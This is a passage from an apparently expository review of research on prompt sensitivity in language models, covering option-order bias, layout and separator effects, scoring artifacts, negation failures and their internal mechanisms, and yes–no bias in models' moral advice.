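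The method corrects for letter and position together, so it works even if we don't know which of them causes the bias. But it needs the probabilities of the labels, which are often unavailable for commercial models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate them from 100 sampled answers. The method also assumes that the bias stays much the same from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues found that an estimate from one subject worked reasonably well in another, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. But Haiku's results differed greatly between two judging tasks, which suggests that a new kind of task needs a new estimate.

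The most thorough remedy is to change the model so that its computation contains no information about the order of the options. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) does this to an existing model by preventing the tokens of each option from using information from the other options, and by giving all the options the same starting position. The model can still use every option when it answers, but its output is exactly the same for every order.

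The method behind this guarantee stops the model from comparing the options while it reads them and gives it input unlike anything it saw in training. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) warns that this mismatch can make a model worse at ordinary requests and proposes further training to address it. *Set-LLM* (2025) changes the architecture more deeply, replacing both the one-directional rule and the usual position encoding. It restores some information about order, because a model that ignored all order would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same sentence.

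In some lists, the order matters. An option such as "none of the above" makes sense only in relation to the others, and "both A and B" also depends on the labels. *RoToR* (2025) handles such mixed cases by running an ordinary and an order-independent version of the model and using their confidence to choose between them. This restores some sensitivity to order where it is useful, but loses the guarantee that reordering never changes the answer.

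## How much does the layout of a prompt matter?

A prompt's layout includes the letters beside the answer options, the colon after "Question", the capitals, the blank lines and the marks between examples. Changing these usually doesn't change what a prompt means, so it shouldn't change a model's answer either. *Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's answers or score when a prompt changes in form but not in meaning.

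Changing a prompt's layout tests this more cleanly than changing its wording, because a reworded request, like Riasat's about genes, can be interpreted as a different request, while a missing colon is harder to interpret as a change in meaning.

### Searching for the best and worst layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines which changes count as changes to a prompt's layout. It treats a prompt as a set of fields, such as "Passage: ..." and "Answer: ...". An experimenter may change the separator after each field's name, the spaces or line breaks between fields, the capitalization of the names, and the markers in a list, such as "(A)", "[1]" or "II". The wording of the names must stay the same, and layouts that look unnatural are excluded.

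A single change of this kind could have a large effect on accuracy:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Mark two sentences [A] and [B] instead of [I] and [II] | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to small letters | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Change "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

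For these examples, Sclar and colleagues counted the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model always gave a valid answer. The first task had four possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. With the colons in place, the model scored only 4.3%, so something was making it favour wrong answers.

Testing every layout on every question is expensive, so the same researchers wrote FormatSpread, a program that searches a random sample of layouts for the best and the worst. It treats each layout like a slot machine with an unknown payout. If layout $i$ has so far produced $s_i$ right answers to $n_i$ questions, the program draws a plausible accuracy for it from

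$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + s_i,\; \beta_i + n_i - s_i),$$

where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express a starting guess. This distribution narrows as results come in. The program tries the layout with the highest draw on another batch of questions, then draws again, so it spends most of its effort on layouts that might be the best. Halfway through its budget, it switches to looking for the worst. The *spread* is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst.

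With 320 layouts and 1,000 questions, a full test of one task would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread used 40,000. These were the spreads across 53 classification tasks:

| Model | Median spread | Spread in the top quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.171 | 0.292 or more | 0.876 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.064 | 0.148 or more | 0.562 |

On a typical task, LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy varied by 17 percentage points depending on the layout, and on one task it varied by 88. GPT-3.5's accuracy varied less, even though Sclar and colleagues scored it with a method that tends to widen the spread. They checked whether its written answer began with the right text, because OpenAI did not provide the model's full probabilities. Both models are long out of date.

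A spread compares the best and worst of 320 layouts, so it overstates the difference most users would see. When Sclar and colleagues chose answers by probability, 11% of single layout changes moved accuracy by five points or more, but nobody could tell in advance which ones would. When the researchers made two changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance. A good layout for one model could also be a bad one for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other model led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time.

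Models from 2024 had similar problems. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters as the separator between the worked examples before each question, and changed nothing else. On the MMLU exam questions, the accuracy of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights varied by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% across all 30 characters, and scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The question mark was an unusually bad choice, and perhaps not a neutral one, since it normally ends a question. When the researchers added a line naming the separator, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. Part of the problem may have been identifying where one example ended and the next began.

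### How much of this is a scoring problem?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the main objection to this research, which is that chat models often give the right answer and the scoring software misses it. If the answer key has "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", for example, a program that counts matching words gives it half marks. Developers also train chat models on instructions in many layouts, so it would be odd if a new layout made them fail completely.

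Multiple-choice tests have a less obvious version of this problem. For open models, the software often compares the probabilities of the options rather than using a written answer. But some of Hua and colleagues' prompts ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model about to write "I" gives very little probability to any option as its next words, and the small differences between the options may have little to do with which one it would choose.

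To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 templates. They scored the answers in the usual way where they could, and also had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each written answer with the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores that far apart can't have so small a standard deviation. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

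The judge also made model rankings more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. With the judge, agreement on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as steady as a judge's. A judge also steadied the scores of an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, cutting their standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.018. Scoring therefore probably inflated some early estimates of prompt sensitivity, but it can't explain all of Sclar and colleagues' results. Their LLaMA-2 figures came from models that had seen worked examples of the expected answer, and the software considered only valid options. When they instead required the written answer to begin with the right text,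 the share of single changes that moved accuracy by five points or more rose from 11% to 24%. About half of the large shifts under this stricter scoring may therefore have come from the scoring itself.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four models questions from seven benchmarks in five layouts and recorded how often software could extract an answer from the replies. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an average gap of 76 points between its best and worst layouts. One layout asked for JSON, a data format that programs can read, and told the model not to add markdown, the formatting symbols used by many chat programs. Phi-4 began 85% of its replies with markdown anyway. The software could read only 2.8% of the replies, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen-2.5-72B, whose answers were almost always readable, had a gap of only 2.4 points, some of which could be noise.

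Across all models, tasks and layouts, readability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. Some of this correlation arises because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Mehta also cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which left little room for an answer in the layout that asked for reasoning first. Ignoring an instruction about JSON is a failure and could break a program that depends on the reply, but it does not show that the model's answer to the question changed.

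### A steady average can hide changed answers

Hua and colleagues' conclusion is about scores, which can stay the same while the answers behind them change, as with option order. If a model's accuracy is $a$ in one layout and $b$ in another, the share $f$ of questions that it gets right in only one of them can be anywhere in the range

$$|a-b| \;\le\; f \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b).$$

A model that scores 90% in both layouts could have changed between right and wrong on anything from none to 20% of the questions.

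Hua and colleagues' own data show that such changes happened. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model's answers in all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, at least one template made the difference. The results for the three multiple-choice benchmarks also show that ARC-Challenge was the most favourable case:

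| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, usual scoring | Ranking agreement, judged answers | Same correctness in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The rankings cover the four open models, and the last column covers Gemma-2 alone. On almost half of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Gemma-2 was right in some templates and wrong in others. The figures miss some contradictions, because a model that switched from one wrong answer to another counted as unchanged. The researchers had the models always choose the most likely token, so random sampling can't have caused the changes in their answers.

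On the other hand, a question counts as changed if just one of 12 templates gives a different result. Someone comparing two templates would see fewer changes. Hua and colleagues report an agreement score, $\kappa$, from which one can estimate the share $D$ of questions on which two randomly chosen templates disagree about correctness:

$$D = (1-\kappa)\cdot 2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the model's average accuracy. For ARC-Challenge, $\kappa$ was 0.77 and accuracy was about 90%, so $D$ is about 4%. For GPQA-Diamond, $\kappa$ was 0.67. Since $2p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.5, $D$ is at most 16%.

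These results separate measurement effects from changes in behaviour fairly well for chat models of this kind. The huge swings in Gemma-2's score were mostly measurement effects. The answers to individual questions did change, because people who read them still found some right and some wrong. These changes were uncommon on easy questions and more common on hard ones, much like the effect of option order.

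It is less clear how much of this behaviour comes from layout, because Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the instructions, which changed wording and layout together. On the mathematics benchmark, they also changed the worked examples. They tested models ranging from open models with 7 to 9 billion weights to GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025, which included neither the smallest models nor the newest.

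*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a model used as a judge is also sensitive to its prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), rewording a judge's instructions changed which of two responses it usually preferred in 5 of 20 cases. This is only a small worry for Hua and colleagues' results, because their judge was given the correct answer, which makes judging much easier than choosing between two responses. Its verdicts also agreed closely with those of the human markers.

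### Moral and medical judgments

The experiment on moral dilemmas in Lin's review comes from *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025). In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model has to choose between two outcomes, such as the deaths of three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", or kept the labels and put double bars between the parts of the prompt. They also wrote clear-cut versions in which one option killed people and the other killed nobody.

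| Model | Choices changed by "(A)" and "(B)" | Choices changed by double bars | Clear-cut accuracy, "Case 1" and "Case 2" | Clear-cut accuracy, "(A)" and "(B)" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 25.4% | 90.9% | 53.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 11.5% | 89.9% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 28.2% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 10.9% | 99.7% | 97.7% |

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain these changes, since Oh and Demberg counted only cases where the model clearly chose one option both times. Random sampling is a more serious concern, because the models picked their tokens partly at random and the study does not report how often their answers changed when the prompt stayed the same. For Llama 3.1 70B, though, chance presumably accounts for no more than the 10.9% of choices that changed with the double bars. The new labels would then account for the remaining nine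 or so percentage points.

The clear-cut cases show that the three stronger models could follow the instructions under either set of labels. They were unreliable when they had to weigh one group of lives against another, which fits the pattern that a prompt's form matters most when a model has no firm preference. With the new labels, Llama 2 7B did little better than guessing even when the choice was whether the car should kill people or spare them.

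Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the earlier experiment they were checking. In about 75% of the scenarios that set more lives against fewer, "Case 1" was the option that spared more people. A model that always chose "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to care about saving lives. It would also have appeared to value pets over people, because "Case 1" spared the pets about as often. This measurement error made a preference for a label look like a stable moral view, whereas the errors in Hua and colleagues' examples had the opposite effect.

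*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models on medical exam questions after replacing words with synonyms or restructuring sentences. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with synonyms and to 94.2% with restructured sentences, and the other models' rates fell by similar amounts. These results are milder than the paper's warning that models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes.

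One of Alkaeed's examples includes both kinds of failure. The patient is a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest, and the right diagnosis is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model still gave this diagnosis but used the wrong field names in its JSON reply. When the prompt's structure changed, the model diagnosed fluid in the lungs. A strict scoring program might mark both replies wrong, but only the second could mislead a doctor.

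Alkaeed's figures don't show how common each kind was, because the study defines response rate as the share of valid responses but elsewhere treats it as a measure of correctness. Some substitutions also changed the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". The study is weak evidence about layout and about the medical reliability of current models.

### Why a small change can reach the answer

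Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain the effect by treating a model as a mathematical function. At any given layer, the model represents the prompt as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, and the remaining layers turn this into a probability for each possible next token. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning have representations $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at one point, gives the change in the log-probability of the correct token $y$:

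$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^\top (\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0).$$

The change can be no larger than the length of the slope multiplied by the distance between the representations:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|.$$

For example, if the slope had length 0.05 and the representations were 20 apart, the log-probability could change by up to 1, which would multiply or divide the correct token's probability by up to 2.7.

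A model could keep this limit low by moving prompts with the same meaning closer together. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier similarly moves pictures of the same kind of object closer together through much of its network. Language models instead moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising.

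The probability can change much less than a high limit allows. If the difference between two representations is at right angles to the slope, the probability hardly changes, however far apart they are. The approximation is also only reliable for small distances. The comparison with images is uneven because Liu and Chu scaled the image representations to length one, so no two can be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 means that they did not scale the language model's representations this way, so part of the growth may come from representations getting longer from layer to layer.

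Liu and Chu also forced the representations of two prompts to match at one layer, and the model became less sensitive. This confirms that the difference passes through that layer, but it doesn't identify the cause, because removing the difference would probably reduce sensitivity whatever the cause was. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The largest model they tested had 4 billion weights. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied larger and smaller open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They found that a new layout often changed how words in the question combined to affect the answer, even when the answer stayed the same.

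Liu and Chu compared how far different edits to a prompt moved a model's representations. In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved them furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation. Replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Liu and Chu attribute this order to how the edits change the prompt's tokens. A typing error can split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a synonym leaves most of the tokens as they were.

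Spaces and line breaks are tokens or parts of tokens, so an invisible change can give the model a different sequence to continue. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights solved between 0% and 34% of a set of programming problems, depending on which spaces or line breaks ended the prompt. The number of tokens may also matter. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B was worse at looking up values in a long list when the separators split the text into more tokens. But token count can't explain the results for every model, because many separators produce the same number of tokens in LLaMA-2.

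People would probably rank the edits differently. A reader can skip over a typing error or an extra space, but a synonym might carry a slightly different meaning. Oh and Demberg cite survey research from 2024 in which changes such as typing errors altered models' answers, though people are known to cope with them. Layout can affect people too, for example when a form is badly designed. None of the layout experiments described here gave people the same questions in two layouts, so they can't show how large the effect on people would be.

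## Do models treat a statement and its negation as opposites?

Unlike reordering options or removing a colon, adding "not" to a question should usually change the answer, so a model can contradict itself by giving the same answer to both versions. It may ignore the "not" and say "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. It may say yes to both a statement and its negation, or no to both. Its advice may also depend on how the user phrases the question. If the model answers "no" to both "Should I report my employer?" and "Should I keep quiet?", two people in the same situation can get opposite advice.

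### Ignoring "not"

In *Negated and misprimed probes for pretrained language models* (2020), Kassner and Schütze gave models from the time of BERT pairs of incomplete sentences, such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...". The models often filled both blanks with the same word.

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested autoregressive models on sentences like "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", where "painkiller" and "medicine" are wrong completions. Larger models made more of these mistakes, and the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million weights, did best. Putting the positive sentence before the negated one made the models much more likely to repeat the wrong word. On most tests of reasoning with negation, the models did worse than chance, and only the latest instruction-tuned model did better.

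Truong and colleagues link the effect of size to larger models memorising more of their training text. But a model can also score better on their measure because it knows less. If it never learned what ibuprofen is, it will seldom complete the sentence with "painkiller", whether or not it takes the "n't" into account.

Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at questions that a model answered correctly without the negation. They took questions from six existing benchmarks, covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each. Nothing else differed within a pair. They then removed 17% of the pairs, mostly because "never" had added a meaning about time. The remaining 105,048 pairs gave these results on the test portion:

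| Model | Ordinary questions right | Changed the answer under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
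| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

When the models did change their answer, they nearly always replaced one city with another or one colour with another, so they had usually identified the kind of answer the question required. Within the Gemma family, larger models changed their answers more often, the reverse of the older trend.

GPT-5.6 Luna both took the test and scored it. This is probably a minor problem, because on a sample of Gemma's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human markers 98% of the time about whether an answer was a repeat. The markers, who all helped write the study, also checked 240 of the questions and almost always agreed that the meaning was clear. But they knew what the questions were for, so their agreement doesn't show how other people would answer.

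The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This is strange, since someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to rule Madrid out.

The models also favoured particular answers to negated questions, which Yoon and colleagues call *negation bias*. A favoured answer is often correct. For example, "Paris" correctly answers "What is not the capital of this country?" for every country except France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53.2% of the time when its original answer differed from the favoured one, but only 34.2% of the time when the two were the same.

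### What happens inside the model

A model that repeats its answer may still have responded to the "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a ..." and the same prompt with "not". For each pair, they compared the scores of two candidate words, here "frog" and "mammal". Let $\ell_P(w)$ be the model's score for the word $w$ after the prompt $P$, and let

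$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(\text{mammal}) - \ell_P(\text{frog}).$$

This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities. The model gets the negated prompt right if $\Delta$ is above zero. Zhou and colleagues call it *sensitive* to the negation if $\Delta$ is higher with "not" than without it, even if it stays below zero. Suppose "frog" is a hundred times as likely as "mammal" without the "not", and twice as likely with it. The "not" has a large effect in the right direction, but the model still answers "frog".

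This was the usual pattern. The models chose the right word for 92% to 97% of the ordinary prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Adding "not" still moved the scores in the right direction in 95% to 98% of the pairs.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause of these errors by restricting *attention*, the part of each layer that carries information from one token to another. From a chosen layer upwards, the last token of the prompt could draw only on itself and on the first token, which contains nothing useful. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B, while accuracy on ordinary prompts barely fell. The late attention layers had been promoting words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the "not".

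These are the best results from trying every starting layer on the same prompts, so they somewhat overstate how well the models do. Even so, both models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut can't be the only cause of the failures.

Zhou and colleagues used saved versions of OLMo 2 to trace the shortcut to pretraining. The model's accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. A model answering at random would have stayed near 50%, so the drop suggests that OLMo 2 learned which words go together before it learned to override those associations.

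Zhou and colleagues also tested two explanations of how models arrive at the right answer. A model might *suppress* the negated concept, by thinking of animals in general and then pushing down the amphibians. Or it might *construct* a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not an amphibian" directly promotes "mammal". They found signs of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Llama, the process works roughly like this:

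1. By the fourth layer, attention has copied information about "not" to the position of the negated word.
2. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined information to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention there makes accuracy drop sharply.
3. Later layers turn this into particular answers.

Zhou and colleagues translated the middle layers' output directly into words. After "not gas", the output promoted "solid", and after "not in Asia" it promoted "America". Words related to the negated phrase were among the ten most promoted in over 80% of examples, while words for the concept itself were among the ten most suppressed in just over 30%. The researchers conclude that construction plays the larger part. But an example counted if even one matching word appeared in any of several layers, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia", so the test would favour construction even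 if construction and suppression were equally strong.

Yoon and colleagues give suppression a bigger role. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" changed the model's internal state in much the same way regardless of the original answer. Subtracting this common change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The change therefore seems to be a general signal to answer differently that doesn't specify which answer to exclude.

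They also compared successes with failures. One attention head (a unit that carries information between tokens) attends to the part of the question that identifies the answer, such as "Spain". When the model handled the negation correctly, the share of the head's attention on that part fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its original answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the changes that negation caused in a chosen set of neurons fixed about 41% of the failures, so in those cases the model had been making the right correction too weakly.

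The two accounts are compatible, because a correction can be too weak when late layers are pushing the other way. The questions also differed in how many answers the negation left open. "Not a gas" leaves solids and liquids, so a model can build a useful representation of it, whereas "not Madrid" leaves every other city. Perhaps all a model can do then is make "Madrid" less likely and give another city that was already likely.

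### How people handle "not"

People's first reactions to negated sentences can also look as if the "not" were missing. In a 1983 study, Fischler and colleagues recorded brain activity while people read sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a vehicle". An unexpected word normally produces a larger electrical response about 400 milliseconds after it appears. "Vehicle" produced this larger response even in "A robin is not a vehicle", which is true. The response seemed to reflect only the mismatch between robins and vehicles.

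The mismatch was partly due to the test sentences, since hardly anyone needs to be told that a robin is not a vehicle. In 2008, Nieuwland and Kuperberg used more informative negations, such as that scuba diving isn't very dangerous with proper equipment, and the mismatch disappeared. Yoon and colleagues' test has the same limitation, since people seldom have a reason to ask what is not the capital of Spain.

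An early brain response is a poor comparison for a model's finished answer. People take longer to judge whether a sentence is true when it is negated, but they usually get it right. The 45% to 58% in Zhou and colleagues' test would be a very bad score for an adult trying to complete the sentences correctly.

People sometimes forget the "not" in a statement they remember. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein argued in 2004 that this is more likely when the negated word has no ready opposite. People can easily remember "not guilty" as "innocent". Without such an opposite, they have to remember the original idea with a "not" attached, and they can later forget the "not". This is close to the difference between constructing a new meaning and suppressing an old one.

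Zuanazzi and colleagues found in 2024 that negation weakens the brain's representation of an adjective rather than turning it into its opposite. Yoon and colleagues' contrast between people, who rule out the original answer, and models, which only weaken it, may therefore be too sharp. People and models could still have very different error rates even if they process negation in similar ways, and none of the experiments discussed here gave both the same negated questions.

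### Saying yes to both

Current models do much better when the question only requires a yes or no. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 short logic questions and several variations on each. In one example, the model is told that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asked whether the ground is wet or, in a variation, whether it is *not* wet. GPT-5.4, without reasoning, answered both versions correctly for 98.6% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 for 96.9%, and the small GPT-5.4-mini for 94.6%. The models therefore contradicted themselves on at most about 1% to 5% of these pairs.

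The prompt may have helped, since it described the models as logical reasoning assistants, which discourages them from treating "not" as a mistake. It also listed "cannot be determined" as a possible answer.

Stacked negations were harder. GPT-5.4 answered every variation correctly for only half of the questions with up to three negations, though this rose to 94% with reasoning. Gu and Chen say that people have the same kind of trouble to a much smaller degree, but they didn't test any people. Many readers would have to work step by step through a question that puts three negations in front of "cats are mammals".

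Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found far worse results with a different set of questions. They gave 29 models statements about what is possible, probable or certain, and asked what follows. For example, if someone must be at the party, it is at least probable that they are there. They turned reasoning off wherever the software allowed it. In one comparison, they negated the same questions in two ways, such as "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it not correct that ...?". Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid".

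A score well below 50% on yes-or-no questions needs an explanation, because guessing would do better. Hasan and colleagues suggest one themselves. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Paris is in France?" invites the listener to agree, and most people would say yes. The benchmark counts "yes" as wrong. For models that always answered yes or no, one can work out the score under this everyday reading by subtracting the official score from 100%:

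| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" | The same "not" answers, everyday reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |

On this reading, the two Claude models did about as well with "not" as with the prefix. The last column favors models that tend to say yes, since one that always did would score 73%. But Opus said yes to only 66% of these questions, so its answers must have depended partly on their content. Gemma seems to have switched between readings, which is a real inconsistency. The everyday reading can't explain everything, because the models averaged 56.5% on "Is it not probable that ...?", which invites agreement in the same way.

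Some smaller models agreed with both a statement and its negation. Qwen3 0.6B said yes to 99.7% of the valid conclusions and to 84% of their negations. Other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, tended to say no. To keep this bias from inflating scores, Hasan and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for questions where the right answer was yes and where it was no, and took the lower figure. A model that always says yes then scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. The result was nearly the same without negated questions, so negation exposes the preference for one answer but is not its main cause.

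Some people also fail in this way. They agree with almost any statement in a survey, including a statement and its reverse, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. The models in Lin's review that agreed they were both extroverts and introverts look similar. But Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of the previous generation leaned the other way, favouring "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

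Models can still recognise a contradiction when they see one. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether various sentences made sense. Taken together, the models judged contradictions such as "it is raining, but it isn't" less sensible than sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which is odd but could be true. People rank such sentences in the same order. As with reversed facts, the task is much easier when both halves appear in one prompt than when they appear in separate conversations.

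Asher and Bhar (2024) prove in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* that the probabilities a model assigns to a sentence and its negation as pieces of text can't add up to 1 if any other text is possible. This alone doesn't force the model to answer yes to both.

### Advice that depends on the question

Saying no to everything does more harm when people ask what to do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work. They tested for two easily confused biases: *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing, and *yes–no bias*, a preference for answering "yes" or "no" regardless of which action that answer recommends.

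Asking the question both ways separates them. Suppose a model says yes to "Should she report her employer?" 30% of the time, and no to "Should she keep quiet?" 60% of the time. Call these two rates of recommending a report $p_+$ and $p_-$. A later study by Huang uses the quantities

$$b = p_+ - p_-, \qquad z = p_+ + p_- - 1.$$

In this invented example, $b$ is −0.3, a bias towards the word "no", and $z$ is −0.1, a slight preference for not reporting. A model with no yes–no bias would recommend reporting equally often under both questions, so its $b$ would be zero.

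Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes the four experiments. In the first, researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people in the United States. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and also tended to answer no. In the second, researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and tested 474 new people. The models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The third experiment found the same with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate. According to the preprint by Cheung and colleagues, GPT-4o was an exception in the second experiment, where it did not lean towards no.

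Researchers gave people and models the same material and varied it in the same way, which is rare. People showed omission bias too, but less strongly than the models. They did not show the models' lean towards "no" in these experiments, and Cheung told 404 Media that it was "not something that's shown in humans". However, people's answers did shift somewhat with the wording, and people who agree with everything in surveys have the opposite bias, towards "yes".

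The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. If models had copied the lean towards "no" from human writing, the pretrained version should have had it too. Maier, a co-author, attributes the biases to the training meant to make chatbots behave well. The experiment covered only one family of models, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of GPT or Claude.

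All these models are now old, but Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the exercise with ten newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million prompts. Some of the yes-or-no prompts asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and the others asked whether it opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the answers, because a model that seems to favor "no" may only favor the second option.

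Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, with $b$ at −0.91, close to the limit of −1. It chose "no" almost regardless of what "no" meant. About 0.70 of the bias came from the word "no" itself and 0.21 from its position. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because some of the model's answers were unusable. With reasoning, the bias shrank to about −0.2.

GPT-5.6 Luna seemed nearly free of bias on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order, Luna leaned by 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question. It tended to agree both that it approved of something and that it opposed it. A bias against the word "yes" may have hidden this in the yes-or-no version. The usual test, which reverses the question and checks that the answers are consistent, would have rated Luna among the best models.

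The biases mattered most in close decisions. Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, and used the difference between the ratings as the model's underlying preference $\theta$, from −1 to 1. The chance of recommending the action then roughly follows

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}},$$

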